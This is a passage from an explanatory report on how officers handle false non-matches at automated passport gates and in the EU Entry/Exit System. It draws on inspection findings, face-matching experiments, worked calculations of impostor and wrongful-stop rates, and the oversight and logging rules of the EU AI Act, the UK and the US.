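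Local managers could not tell how much of the work came from false non-matches. Until 2021, they received a breakdown of referrals that included the number of passengers who had failed the face check. After a change of computer system, they received only the total numbers of passengers and referrals. They could no longer use these reports to find out whether bad lighting at the gates or old immigration records had caused a long queue.

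The Home Office (2024) accepted five of the six recommendations in full and the one about radios in part. It promised that local managers would address the one-hour limit and the number of roving officers by 31 March 2024, "bearing in mind the need to maintain business delivery". This qualification could make the promise much weaker, because managers had been breaking the limit in busy periods. The Home Office also said that it had introduced more detailed reports on each gate, but did not say whether these listed face recognition failures separately.

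Neal concluded that protection of the border was "neither effective nor efficient". The inspections are good evidence that officers were distracted and worked longer than the rules allowed, but they did not measure how many impostors got through as a result.

Airports can also affect the workload through their own staff. Many employ hosts, who direct passengers to the right queue and show them how to use the gates. Border Force staff told inspectors that hosts cut referrals by half, though this is an impression rather than a measurement. In the queueing example, halving the FNMR from 4 to 2 per cent would reduce the number of travellers reaching the desk from 48 an hour, far more than one officer can handle, to 24.

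Heathrow withdrew its hosts at the end of August 2020 to save money, and roving officers had to take over some of the queue management. After several passengers entered the gates with babies, Border Force closed the gates in Terminal 2 on 13 September. It reopened them two days later, after the airport supplied more staff.

### Supervising ten gates at once

When Border Force doubled the number of gates per monitoring officer to ten, it automated some of the officer's decisions so that officers would be "doing less with each gate", according to its own evaluation. If each gate handles a traveller every 30 seconds, the officer is responsible for 1,200 travellers an hour, or one every three seconds. Nobody can properly compare two faces in three seconds while watching nine other gates, so the officer has to rely on the system to flag travellers who need attention.

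With an FNMR of 5 per cent, the system would flag a genuine traveller once a minute on average. In a shift of an hour and 45 minutes, as at Stansted, an officer would handle about 105 false non-matches, as well as watchlist matches, children who need authorisation and faults in the gates. Inspectors counted four outages in two hours there, one of which affected five gates for about 15 minutes. Monitoring officers had to log the faults and try to restart the system.

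Boredom may be the problem at quieter times. One monitoring officer said there was not a lot to do "other than look at the screen". Frontex recommends that officers do surveillance for at most 30 minutes and change tasks every 20 to 30 minutes, but it allows longer periods when the flow of travellers is moderate or there are natural breaks between flights.

The research mentioned earlier on time pressure and long sessions partly supports such limits, since it suggests that a hurried or tired officer would err mainly by missing impostors.

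Managers would find it hard to notice the decline. The officer in the earlier example, who recognised 70 per cent of impostors, caught one about every 14 shifts. If tiredness reduced that rate to 50 per cent, the officer would catch one about every 20 shifts. With so few cases, it could take years to tell whether an officer was catching fewer impostors because of tiredness or by chance.

The experiments can't show how large the decline would be at an airport, where the work is more varied and has many more interruptions.

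### The EU's Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System has caused much longer queues than any recorded in the British inspections, but false non-matches are probably not the main cause. Twenty-nine countries introduced the system in stages from 12 October 2025 until it was fully in force on 10 April 2026.

In December 2025, when countries had to register only 10 per cent of the visitors the Entry/Exit System covers, processing times had risen by up to 70 per cent, according to International Airport Review. In February, ACI EUROPE's *Airports and airlines call for immediate Schengen Entry/Exit System (EES) review* (2026) reported waits of up to two hours. By the end of March, when countries had to register half of these visitors, the airline association A4E (2026) reported that waits regularly reached two hours at peak times.

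On the first day of full operation, A4E reported peak waits of two to three hours and a flight to the UK that left without 51 passengers. In July, *European airports urge EES suspension as delays hit five hours* (Lilley, 2026) reported queues of up to five hours.

These figures come mostly from airports and airlines, which wanted the EU to relax the rules, and describe the worst times at the worst places. The European Commission acknowledged difficulties at only about 20 border crossing points, according to EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*. But the problems have lasted, and the travel industry was still complaining about the waits in December 2026, according to *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* (Cudahy, 2026).

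Governments have responded to long queues by collecting less biometric data. In April 2026 the Commission confirmed that countries could partially suspend biometric collection until September if waits became excessive, as Agence Europe reported. Border authorities were already using this option extensively on the first day of full operation, when the two- to three-hour waits occurred.

The Commission refused to go further and let countries suspend the whole system whenever passenger numbers exceeded the border's capacity. Airports and airlines had asked for this, at least for July and August, in an open letter of 1 July, according to Centre for Aviation's *ACI EUROPE, A4E and IATA call for 'immediate intervention'* (2026).

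Corry (2026) reported in *No more opt-outs for airport queues* that the option to suspend biometric collection was due to expire on 6 September and that nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for an extension. Officially, there was to be no extension, but a week after the deadline Liang (2026) reported in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* that officials had informally allowed countries to delay full biometric checks indefinitely.

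Suspending biometric collection prevents false non-matches because no comparison takes place. The officer has no non-matches to dismiss, but also gets no automated warning of an impostor. For a first-time visitor, suspension only postpones some of the work, because another officer will have to take the fingerprints and photograph on a later trip.

### Enrolment or failed matching?

Delays in the Entry/Exit System can come from enrolment or from failed matching. Enrolment takes time even if everything works, while failed matching can delay visitors only on later trips, once they have a record. More kiosks would speed up enrolment, but a better camera or algorithm might do more to reduce false non-matches.

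The available evidence points mainly to enrolment and staffing as the causes of long waits. Waits were already long in the early months, when most visitors had no record to compare with. In March, the airports blamed a shortage of border guards, faulty self-service kiosks and limited use of automated gates, according to Centre for Aviation's *ACI EUROPE calls for EES suspension option during summer 2026* (2026). They did not list failed matching as a cause, though they may not know how often it happens.

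A rough calculation also suggests that enrolment has taken far more time than false non-matches. The EPP Group, a political group in the European Parliament that supports the system, counted more than 110 million border crossings by 52 million travellers. That makes 52 million first crossings and about 58 million later ones. If each enrolment adds one minute, 2 per cent of later crossings end in a false non-match, and each false non-match takes an officer two minutes, enrolment would have taken 52 million minutes and false non-matches about 2.3 million. Even with an FNMR of 5 per cent, the figure for false non-matches would be only 5.8 million minutes.

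The one-minute and two-minute figures and both FNMRs are invented, and countries did not collect or compare biometrics at every crossing. But the assumptions would have to be badly wrong for false non-matches to account for most of the extra time. Their share of that time should grow as more visitors return with a record already in the system.

Official statistics don't provide measurements to replace these guesses. eu-LISA's report on the first quarter of 2026 (eu-LISA, 2026) counts 19,985 refusals of entry, as well as revoked and extended permissions to stay, but doesn't give the FNMR or the number of failed comparisons. Its report on the last quarter of 2025 gives neither figure, and the EU regulation that lists the statistics for these quarterly reports does not require them.

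Two of the published numbers do not count fingerprint failures, though they might appear to. eu-LISA reported that 978,940 visitors were exempt from giving fingerprints in the first quarter of 2026, but this total combines children under 12 with people who physically cannot give them, so it does not count failed captures. Biometric Update reported that daily fingerprint checks against EU databases rose from about 17,000 to 87,000 in the system's first six months, but these figures do not show how many checks failed to match a genuine traveller.

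## Who gets through, and who is wrongly stopped?

When a gate rejects a traveller, it can only send them to an officer, who may decide that the face and the passport match after all. The number of impostors who enter the country and the number of genuine travellers who have to answer further questions therefore both depend on how well officers compare faces.

### How well officers compare faces without help

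White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested staff at the Sydney passport office. The officers issue passports rather than guard a border, but they routinely check people against ID photographs. In the first test, 34 students walked from desk to desk and handed over cards with code numbers. When the officer typed in a code, a laptop showed a photograph of either that student or another who looked similar. The officer had ten seconds to decide whether the photograph showed the student. The students didn't know which photograph was on the screen, so they couldn't give the answer away by looking nervous.

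The 30 officers accepted 14 per cent of the wrong photographs and rejected 6 per cent of the right ones. In some ways the test was easier than a real passport check. The photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had only 17 students to choose each lookalike from. But half of the photographs were wrong, so the officers had far more reason to be suspicious than they would at an airport.

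Two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photographs on a screen. One photograph in each pair was new, and the other was either two years old or came from an official document such as a driving licence. The two groups together rejected 29 per cent of the pairs that showed the same person and accepted 11 per cent of the pairs that showed different people. The officers took much longer than the students but were not significantly more accurate overall.

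The 29 per cent is relevant to false non-matches because an old photograph is one reason a gate fails to match a genuine traveller, and the officer then has to compare the same face with the same photograph. Officers may therefore wrongly doubt many more than 6 per cent of the genuine travellers who reach the desk. Officers should do better when the gate failed only because the traveller forgot to take off a hat. The age of the photographs may not explain the whole difference between the two tests, because the officers saw a live person in the first and only pictures in the second.

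Years of service made no detectable difference to the Sydney officers' accuracy. *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice* (Papesh, 2018) found the same among 848 American notaries and 67 bank employees, who check identities at work but did no better than 35 students. *An easy game for frauds?* (Wirth and Carbon, 2017) examined experience and time pressure in passport checks. *Understanding Professional Expertise in Unfamiliar Face Matching* reviewed 29 tests, 12 of which found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

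Specialist facial examiners compare faces more accurately than ordinary officers, but they are unlikely to work at the referrals desk, where each traveller gets a minute or two. In White, Dunn and colleagues' *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), participants searched lists of eight faces that an algorithm had picked from a passport database. Ordinary passport officers did no better than students, while highly trained examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than either group.

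Averages also hide wide differences between individual officers. Lander, Bruce and Bindemann (2018), in *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, call such differences one of the largest documented sources of error in face matching. Whether an impostor gets in may depend more on which officer is on duty than on how the gate performs.

### Photographs that blend two faces

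A morph, which blends two people's faces into one photograph, is a harder problem because the picture resembles both of them. *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022) tested 469 people from more than 40 countries, most of them government employees who check identities, along with 103 students. Each participant compared pictures from a real border gate with passport-style photographs and had to say which photographs were genuine and which were morphs. The researchers had retouched the morphs by hand to remove visible traces of the blending.

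The 30 border guards scored 64.7 per cent. The score is the average of the success rates for morphs and genuine photographs, so guessing would give 50. Students scored 56.9 per cent and face comparison experts 72.6. When shown only the suspect photograph, without a live picture beside it, 26 border guards scored 55.2 per cent.

The border guards' figures should be treated with some caution because the paper lists the same two scores for a category called "Other", which may be a copying mistake. Thirty guards is also a small sample, given that individual scores across the whole study ranged from about 20 to 99.5 per cent. The findings for professionals as a group are more reliable. They averaged 64.1 per cent, and longer training in face comparison or document examination brought no significant improvement.

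These participants also knew that they were looking for morphs, and they could zoom in and take as long as they liked. Godage and colleagues cite a smaller experiment in which 28 people were not warned about morphs and only had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. They accepted 68 per cent of the morphs that blended both faces equally. An officer at a busy desk is closer to the position of these 28 people.

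The EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), an EU-funded border technology project's summary of this research, recommends sending a photograph to a human reviewer when the detection algorithm is uncertain. That makes sense if the reviewer notices things the algorithm misses. But border guards who score 65 per cent will often be wrong about those photographs too, and a successful morph may produce a match, so that the traveller never reaches the desk.

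### Can people catch the gate's false matches?

The same question arises for any impostor whom the gate matches by mistake. A monitoring officer could still notice that the two pictures show different people. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people notice this when the mistakes come from modern commercial software.

Researchers ran four algorithms on photographs of about 2,100 people, collected pairs of different people whom the software rated as very similar, and sorted these pairs into three bands. Pairs in the lower-security band would pass a threshold with a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000, but not one of 1 in 10,000. Pairs in the highest band would pass a threshold with an FMR of 1 in 100,000. Then 801 volunteers without training in face comparison each judged 12 pairs, three from each band and three that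 showed the same person.

The volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches in the lower band and 21 per cent in the highest. They recognised only 67 per cent of the true pairs. Sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.81 in the lower band to 1.24 in the highest, so people also tend to confuse the faces that an algorithm most easily confuses.

This was a test of false matches and did not directly measure how people respond to a non-match. The volunteers didn't see the algorithms' verdicts, which would have been "match" for every pair and would probably have persuaded some of them. Nine of the 12 pairs were mismatches, which may have made the volunteers readier to answer "different". That would help explain why they did so badly on the true pairs, and border officers, who hardly ever see a mismatch, might therefore accept more than 21 per cent. On the other hand, Edakoth and colleagues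 chose the most similar pairs in each band.

A stricter threshold leaves officers with harder cases, so they catch a smaller share of the impostors they see, but far fewer impostors get through overall. Suppose a million impostors each present the passport of a random stranger, and an officer compares every matched pair as accurately as these volunteers did. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the gates would match 1,000 impostors, most of them from the lower band, and the officer would accept about 88. At 1 in 100,000, the gates would match 10, and the officer would accept about 2.

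The choice of algorithm may matter as well. In the highest band, the published figures imply that volunteers accepted about 17 per cent of the false matches from two of the algorithms, but 24 and 29 per cent from the other two. All four were similarly accurate on their own. But each algorithm supplied only three pairs in that band, so a few unusually similar faces could explain the difference.

### The gate and the officer together

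In the earlier example of 100,000 travellers, the gates send about 2,000 genuine travellers and practically all 10 impostors to the desk. If officers recognise 60 per cent of the impostors, six go to a further examination and four enter the country. If officers wrongly doubt 20 per cent of the genuine travellers, 400 of them also go to the further examination.

So a gate that stops 999 impostors in 1,000 becomes part of a border that stops 6 in 10. An impostor stays out only if the gate rejects him and the officer then recognises him. If the gate matches a share m of impostors and officers recognise a share d of those they see, the share kept out is:

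(1 − m) × d

This assumes the further examination is always correct. The table shows how many of the 10 impostors enter for different values of m and d. Higher values of m represent impostors who resemble the passport holder.

| Share of impostors the gate matches | Officers recognise 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 7.2 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.0 |

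In the first row, the number of impostors stopped depends almost entirely on the officers. If they recognised 70 per cent of impostors instead of 60, they would stop one more for every 100,000 travellers. Cutting the share of impostors that the gate matches from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent would stop one more for every 18.5 million travellers. In the last row, the number stopped depends almost entirely on the gate. Officers would see only one impostor in ten, so even perfect officers could stop no more than that.

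Without gates, the same officers checking all 100,000 travellers with the same accuracy would still admit four impostors, but they would wrongly doubt about 20,000 genuine travellers instead of 400. On these assumptions, the gates greatly reduce mistakes about genuine travellers but don't catch any impostors whom the officers would have missed. The gates also leave officers more time for each person at the desk, which improves security if they use it to check more carefully. If officers instead assume that every non-match is a machine error and admit everyone, all 10 impostors enter, and the border is less secure than it would be without gates.

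If a better algorithm reduced the share of genuine travellers rejected by the gates to 0.1 per cent, the desk would receive 100 of them instead of 2,000, and officers would wrongly doubt 20 instead of 400. The same four impostors would still enter unless the officers also became more careful.

The 60 and 20 per cent figures are invented and describe a rather poor judge of faces, with a d′ of about 1.1. The next table replaces them with rates from experiments in which people were given no verdict. The last row uses the pairs labelled "unresolved" in Fysh and Bindemann's final experiment.

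| If officers did as well as | Impostors admitted, of 10 | Genuine travellers doubted, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Passport officers meeting people in person (White and colleagues) | 1.4 | 120 |
| Officers and students comparing older photographs (White and colleagues) | 1.1 | 580 |
| Untrained volunteers, lower-security band (Edakoth and colleagues) | 0.9 | 660 |
| Students without a verdict (Fysh and Bindemann) | 6.0 | 240 |

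In the last row, mismatches were rare, as they are at a border, and people missed most of them. People detected impostors better in the first three rows, but at least half of the pairs in those experiments were mismatches. Unlike the participants, real officers can also ask questions and examine the passport.

If officers who recognise 60 per cent of impostors and doubt 20 per cent of genuine travellers became strict enough to recognise 80 per cent of impostors, without getting better at comparing faces, they would doubt 40 per cent of genuine travellers, or 800 people.

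The calculation also treats the gate and the officer as independent, although the same faces tend to cause trouble for both.

### Impostors who came to light

Real cases are a poor guide to how often impostors get through. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* describes impostors with fraudulently obtained genuine passports as a key enabler of organised crime at the UK border, and attributes the lack of a reliable count partly to inadequate records of arrivals.

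The Conversation's *Passport staff miss one in seven fake ID checks* gives the well-known example of two passengers who were travelling under false identities on Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in March 2014. It shows that people do board international flights this way, but it doesn't establish whether a gate or an officer failed, or whether anyone compared the two passengers' faces with the photographs.

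In a case outside border control, the error was clearly human. Papesh describes a group of fraudsters in California who murdered Clifford Lambert, a 75-year-old art dealer, in 2008. One of them then posed as Lambert before a notary, who checked his identification, failed to notice that he was not Lambert, and approved documents giving the group control of Lambert's money. The notary had also taken the man's fingerprint for his records, which eventually helped convict six people.

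Investigators discovered both cases because something much worse than a false identity led them to look. Neither case is known to involve an officer dismissing a gate's correct non-match, so estimates of how often that happens still depend on experiments and invented numbers.

### Genuine travellers who have to prove themselves twice

For most genuine travellers, a false non-match means a wait and a short conversation. But if the officer also doubts a genuine traveller, that person may have to answer questions in another room or hand over more documents. They may also miss a connecting flight or feel accused of a crime.

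Suppose each of the 2,000 genuine travellers in the example loses two minutes at the desk, and each of the 400 whom officers doubt loses another 20. The desk checks would delay travellers by 67 hours in total, and the further examinations would add 133. The officers' mistakes would cause twice as much delay as the gates' mistakes, even though they affect only a fifth as many people. These figures leave out the queue for the desk, which can easily take longer than the check.

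The same people may also be stopped repeatedly, because a bad passport photograph can cause a false non-match on trip after trip. An average rate of 2 per cent could mean that every traveller fails about once in 50 trips, that one traveller in 50 fails every time, or something in between. Someone who fails every time would go to the desk on each of 20 trips. If officers wrongly doubted 20 per cent of the genuine travellers they checked, he could expect them to doubt him on about four of those trips.

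Groups with higher false non-match rates bear more of this burden, even if officers treat everyone at the desk alike. If the gates reject 1 per cent of genuine travellers in one group and 3 per cent in another, and officers doubt 20 per cent of those rejected in each group, then 2 in every 1,000 genuine travellers from the first group will face further examination, compared with 6 in every 1,000 from the second. If officers also find the second group's faces harder to match and doubt 30 per cent of those rejected, its figure rises to 9 in every 1,000, which is 4.5 times the first group's rate instead of 3 times.

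Officers may well find some groups' faces harder to match. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people recognise faces from their own ethnic group better than faces from other groups. This doesn't necessarily lead to more wrongful stops, because an officer who can't tell two strangers apart may also accept an impostor. Bad lighting can add to the problem, because a monitoring officer will struggle with the same picture that the gate failed to match. A referrals officer sees the traveller in person and can correct the mistake.

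### Should every non-match count as suspicious?

British officers are instructed to assume that anyone the gate rejects may be an impostor. If that means looking carefully at each rejected traveller's face, it adds little burden and gives the officer a chance to notice the few real impostors. A stricter policy would send everyone with a non-match for further examination, whatever the officer at the desk thought.

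In the example, the stricter policy would catch all 10 impostors instead of six, but it would also subject 2,000 genuine travellers to the examination instead of 400. That is 400 additional needless examinations for each of the four additional impostors, compared with about 67 for each of the first six. An agency that considers a missed impostor as bad as 100 needless examinations should therefore leave the decision with the officer at the desk.

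The answer depends heavily on the gates' false non-match rate (FNMR). In each case, the table assumes that officers would otherwise recognise six of the 10 impostors and doubt 20 per cent of genuine travellers.

| FNMR | Additional genuine travellers examined | Per additional impostor caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 |
| 2% | 1,600 | 400 |
| 5% | 4,000 | 1,000 |

At 0.1 per cent, the rate the Home Office expected from its planned upgrade, the same agency should examine everyone with a non-match. A rule that would be oppressive with old gates could therefore be reasonable with very accurate ones. Since the number of impostors is unknown, an agency can't be sure how accurate the gates must be to justify examining everyone with a non-match. If 1 in every 100,000 travellers were an impostor, rather than 10 in every 100,000, every figure in the last column would be ten times as high.

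The strict policy looks better if officers at the desk have stopped examining faces at all. They would then admit all 10 impostors, and sending everyone to a further examination would catch them, with 200 needless examinations for each impostor caught. But getting the officers to examine faces again would catch six of them with a third as many needless examinations per impostor.

Examining everyone the gates reject would also remove the officer's discretion, and with it the chance that some officers doubt certain kinds of people more readily than others. The border would still be unfair, because the gates would still reject some groups more often. In the earlier example, 1 per cent of genuine travellers in one group and 3 per cent in the other would be examined further, instead of 0.2 and 0.6 per cent. The ratio would stay the same, but five times as many people from each group would have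 to prove who they are.

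## What do the law and inspectors require of the human check?

EU law requires a border guard to examine any traveller whose identity is in doubt after an automated check. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also require some border systems to help officers resist automation bias. These rules set accuracy limits for the machines but not for the officers. Official inspections have mostly checked whether officers follow procedures and keep proper records, which does not show how often they are right about a traveller's identity.

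### Supervising the gates

The Schengen Borders Code governs checks at the external borders of Europe's passport-free area. Article 8b (consolidated text, EUR-Lex) covers gates used by short-stay visitors whom the Entry/Exit System registers. A border guard must monitor the results of the automated checks and either authorise entry or refer the traveller for further checks. The guard must refer the traveller if the results "put into question the identity of the person", if the traveller does not meet an entry condition, or if there is any doubt, and may do so for other reasons.

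A non-match presumably puts the traveller's identity in question, so the monitoring guard should not simply open the gate. This is stricter than Frontex's 2015 guidance, which left the decision to the operator. The rules on gates came later, in a 2017 amendment. According to one of its recitals, reproduced by EU Monitor, guards need to see the automated results to take appropriate decisions.

The Code is much vaguer about checks at the desk. A guard who doubts a traveller's identity must, where possible, verify at least one of the biometrics in the passport. After a failed face check, the guard could apparently satisfy this rule by running another face comparison. Article 8b does not require guards to record why they decided a non-match was false. The Code requires enough staff to help travellers use the gates, but sets no limit on how many gates one guard may supervise.

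### A second biometric check

The Entry/Exit System gives guards more ways to check a traveller's identity. Its founding regulation, in the version published by EUR-Lex (2021), requires them to check fingerprints if a returning visitor's face does not match the stored record, and the face if the fingerprints do not match. If verification still fails, they may search the whole system to see whether the traveller is registered under another identity.

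The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) requires a false non-match rate (FNMR) below 1 per cent for faces and 0.5 per cent for fingerprints, at a false match rate (FMR) of 0.05 per cent. Frontex's FNMR limits for gates are 5 per cent for faces and 3 per cent for fingerprints, at an FMR of 0.1 per cent.

Suppose the system only just meets these limits, and 10 of 100,000 returning visitors are impostors using the passports of random strangers. About 1,000 genuine visitors and practically all 10 impostors fail the face check. If fingerprint failures are independent of face failures, only about five of those 1,000 genuine visitors also fail the fingerprint check, so 10 of the 15 or so people who fail both are impostors. An officer who dismissed a face non-match as a machine error would be wrong about 1 time in 100, but about two times in three if the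 fingerprints had also failed to match.

The real figure could be lower. Face and fingerprint failures may not be independent, since both checks can fail if a clerk has attached someone else's biometrics to the file. An impostor who resembles the passport holder may pass the face check and never reach the fingerprint check. Some travellers have no usable fingerprints, and The Connexion's *Older Britons struggle with EES due to faded fingerprints* reports that the Commission has not specified an EU-wide procedure for them. The fingerprint check is also unavailable when countries suspend biometric collection to shorten queues.

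The image quality rules are stricter for enrolment than for later checks. A stored live photograph must measure at least 600 by 800 pixels, with at least 120 pixels between the centres of the eyes, and meet a quality threshold. The quality threshold is not compulsory for a live picture used only to verify a returning visitor. The European Commission cites "practical reasons" for this, but acknowledges that a successful match still needs a good enough picture. An officer may therefore receive a non-match based on a picture that would have failed the enrolment threshold.

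eu-LISA must measure the system's accuracy at least once a month. To estimate the FMR, it compares travellers' biometrics with randomly chosen records of other people. The FNMR is harder because eu-LISA has to know that a traveller who failed to match was genuine. The rules count non-matches where someone has confirmed the traveller's identity "by other means", and call the comparisons "assumed" genuine because they might include an impostor. If the other means is an officer's judgement, an impostor whom the officer wrongly admits after a non-match would count as a false non-match. The officer's mistake would then appear in the statistics as the machine's.

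### Is a border gate "high-risk"?

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Two entries in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, could cover a border gate. The entry on remote biometric identification expressly excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as the one-to-one face check at a passport gate.

The Act's entry on border control covers systems for detecting, recognising or identifying people, but excludes the verification of travel documents. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers comparing the traveller's face with the passport photograph, or only checking that the document is authentic. But the Act distinguishes identification from verification, and a one-to-one check does not identify anyone, so an ordinary passport gate is probably not high-risk.

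Having an officer nearby does not affect whether a system is classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. They also treat connected AI systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A gate that combines a one-to-one check with a search for the traveller's face in a database could therefore be high-risk as a whole. So could a passport-free gate that finds the traveller's record by searching, or the Entry/Exit System's search after a failed verification.

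None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). The new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 for systems already on the market, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The original Act gave components of large EU databases, including the Entry/Exit System, until 31 December 2030, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank.

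### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The third paragraph requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The supplier builds some of these into the system and specifies others for the border agency, as the user, to put in place. The fourth paragraph lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

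| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Possible meaning at a gate |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice problems | Know the gate's FNMR and how bad lighting affects it |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | Compare the faces even when the screen shows a match |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a non-match is usually false but still raises the chance of an impostor |
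| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Admit a genuine traveller after a non-match, or stop an impostor after a match |
| (e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | Take a faulty gate out of use |

Clause (b) covers only over-reliance, so it does not address the mistake of dismissing every non-match. Clauses (a) and (c) arguably do, because an officer who makes that mistake has misunderstood what the result means.

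Awareness may not help much either, since wrong labels influenced Fysh and Bindemann's students even after a warning. An officer who uses the power to override in clause (d) can also let an impostor in, if the non-match was true.

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. *EU AI Act human oversight* stresses the word "separately", so the second person cannot simply countersign the first one's decision. This precaution is sensible because Howard and colleagues found that a verdict attributed to a person influenced people about as much as one attributed to a computer.

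The two-person rule will rarely help with a non-match at the border. It does not apply to one-to-one verification. The European Commission's *Article 14* page also lists an exception for border control where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Even without the exception, the rule covers action based on an identification, and a non-match produces no identification for two people to confirm.

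The Act's logging rules have a similar gap. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to include the input data that led to a match and the names of the people who verified the result, but it does not specifically require the input data from searches that found no match.

### Britain and the United States

In all three jurisdictions, an officer decides what to do after a non-match. They differ more in what the traveller can ask for.

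| | Who decides | What the traveller may ask for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Border guard | An appeal against refusal; correction of a wrong record | Data protection authorities; the Commission |
| UK | Border Force officer, with a senior officer's approval for a refusal | Written reasons for refusal; a copy of personal data, with exceptions | Independent Chief Inspector |
| US | Customs and Border Protection officer | For US citizens, a manual check instead of face recognition; for anyone, a redress inquiry | Government Accountability Office; the department's inspector general |

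In the EU, a visitor sent to a thorough second-line check must receive information about its purpose and procedure, and may ask for the officers' names or service numbers. Visitors can also request access to their records in the Entry/Exit System, and the country responsible must reply within 45 days. Access could help someone whose file contains another person's photograph, but the traveller would still have to satisfy the officer on the day. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) lists access to a fair trial and effective remedies among the main human rights at risk from automated border systems.

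At least every three years, national data protection authorities must audit their countries' use of the Entry/Exit System, and the European Data Protection Supervisor must audit eu-LISA. Counting from the system's launch in October 2025, the first audits are due by October 2028. At about the same time, the Commission must evaluate the system, including its effects on fundamental rights and whether its biometric data are adequate. The audits cover data processing, so an officer could wrongly admit an impostor without breaking any rule the auditors check.

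The latest British inspection, Tuckett's *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* (2026), covers refusals in general and gives no separate figures for e-gates. Tuckett reports that Border Force's instructions require officers to examine a passenger further if they have any doubt about the passenger's identity. But officers told inspectors that managers had pressed them to admit passengers they wanted to examine. Long queues had to be reported to senior management, while refusals attracted less attention. Tuckett concluded that some passengers were not examined further even though officers thought it necessary.

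Refusing entry also takes more work than granting it, because a senior officer has to approve the refusal. Inspectors examined 100 refusals and found that someone at the right level had approved all of them, but the notes showed that a manager had later reviewed the case in only two. Of 514 staff who answered a question about feedback, 352 said they had received none on their refusals work in the previous six months.

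Tuckett found no evidence that officers were refusing people inappropriately, and none of the 100 refusals was obviously wrong. However, inspectors did not try to establish whether each one was correct, and in 25 cases they could not find a clearly argued decision in the notes. Inspecting refusals also cannot reveal impostors whom officers admitted.

In the United States, a rule in force since December 2025 lets Customs and Border Protection photograph all non-citizens when they enter or leave. US citizens may decline and have an officer inspect their passport instead. Travellers with repeated problems can use the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme, but they cannot rely on it to resolve a non-match at the desk.

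In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that face matching at departure from the United States had met its accuracy goals but that airlines were not photographing enough passengers. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general concluded that border officers had complied with the face recognition policies at airports. As in Britain, it is easier to audit whether officers followed a procedure than whether they recognised an impostor.

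### Can anyone check the officer's decision?

To judge how officers handle non-matches, an inspector would need to know what the machine reported, what the officer did and who the traveller turned out to be. The table compares these three items with the records required in the Entry/Exit System and those described by British inspectors.

| Record needed | Entry/Exit System | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score and threshold | Not listed among the required log contents | No figures in the inspection reports |
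| Cause of referral | Not listed among the required log contents | A code on the desk officer's screen |
| Officer's verdict | Entries, and refusals with their legal grounds | Refusals, but 7.6% of the records examined had no reason |
| Time taken | Countries must monitor how long checks take | Start of further examination recorded, but hard to extract |
| Later outcome | No required link to the earlier non-match | Little recorded review |

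The Entry/Exit System's logs record when an authority used the system, why, and what data it sent or searched with. Officials may use these logs only for data protection monitoring and data security, so they could not use even a complete log to find out which officers miss impostors. The Commission can ask eu-LISA for statistics on particular aspects of the system. It could request the false non-match rate or the outcomes of failed checks if eu-LISA and national authorities collected the necessary data.

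Published refusal figures do not show how many of the refused passengers had received a non-match. In 2025, officers refused entry to 18,279 people who then left the UK, or about one in every 3,200 non-British arrivals. This total includes people found hiding in vehicles and passengers who chose to go home before officers reached a decision. Where the Home Office had recorded a reason, 53 per cent of refusals were of people who officers did not believe were genuine visitors, and a further 9 per cent were of people with no passport or acceptable identity document.

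Even an accurate refusal rate for travellers with a non-match would be hard to interpret, because a low rate can mean either that there were few impostors or that officers missed them. Suppose two airports each handle 100,000 travellers with a false non-match rate of 1 per cent. At the first, one traveller is an impostor and the officer recognises him. At the second, there are 10 impostors and the officers recognise one. Both airports record about 1,000 non-matches and one refusal, although the second has let in nine impostors.

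A more accurate gate would send fewer genuine travellers to the desk, but would not remove this ambiguity.

Time records would help a little. If officers at the second airport spent five seconds on each traveller, they probably did not compare the faces carefully, although a quick decision can be correct when the traveller has just taken off a hat.

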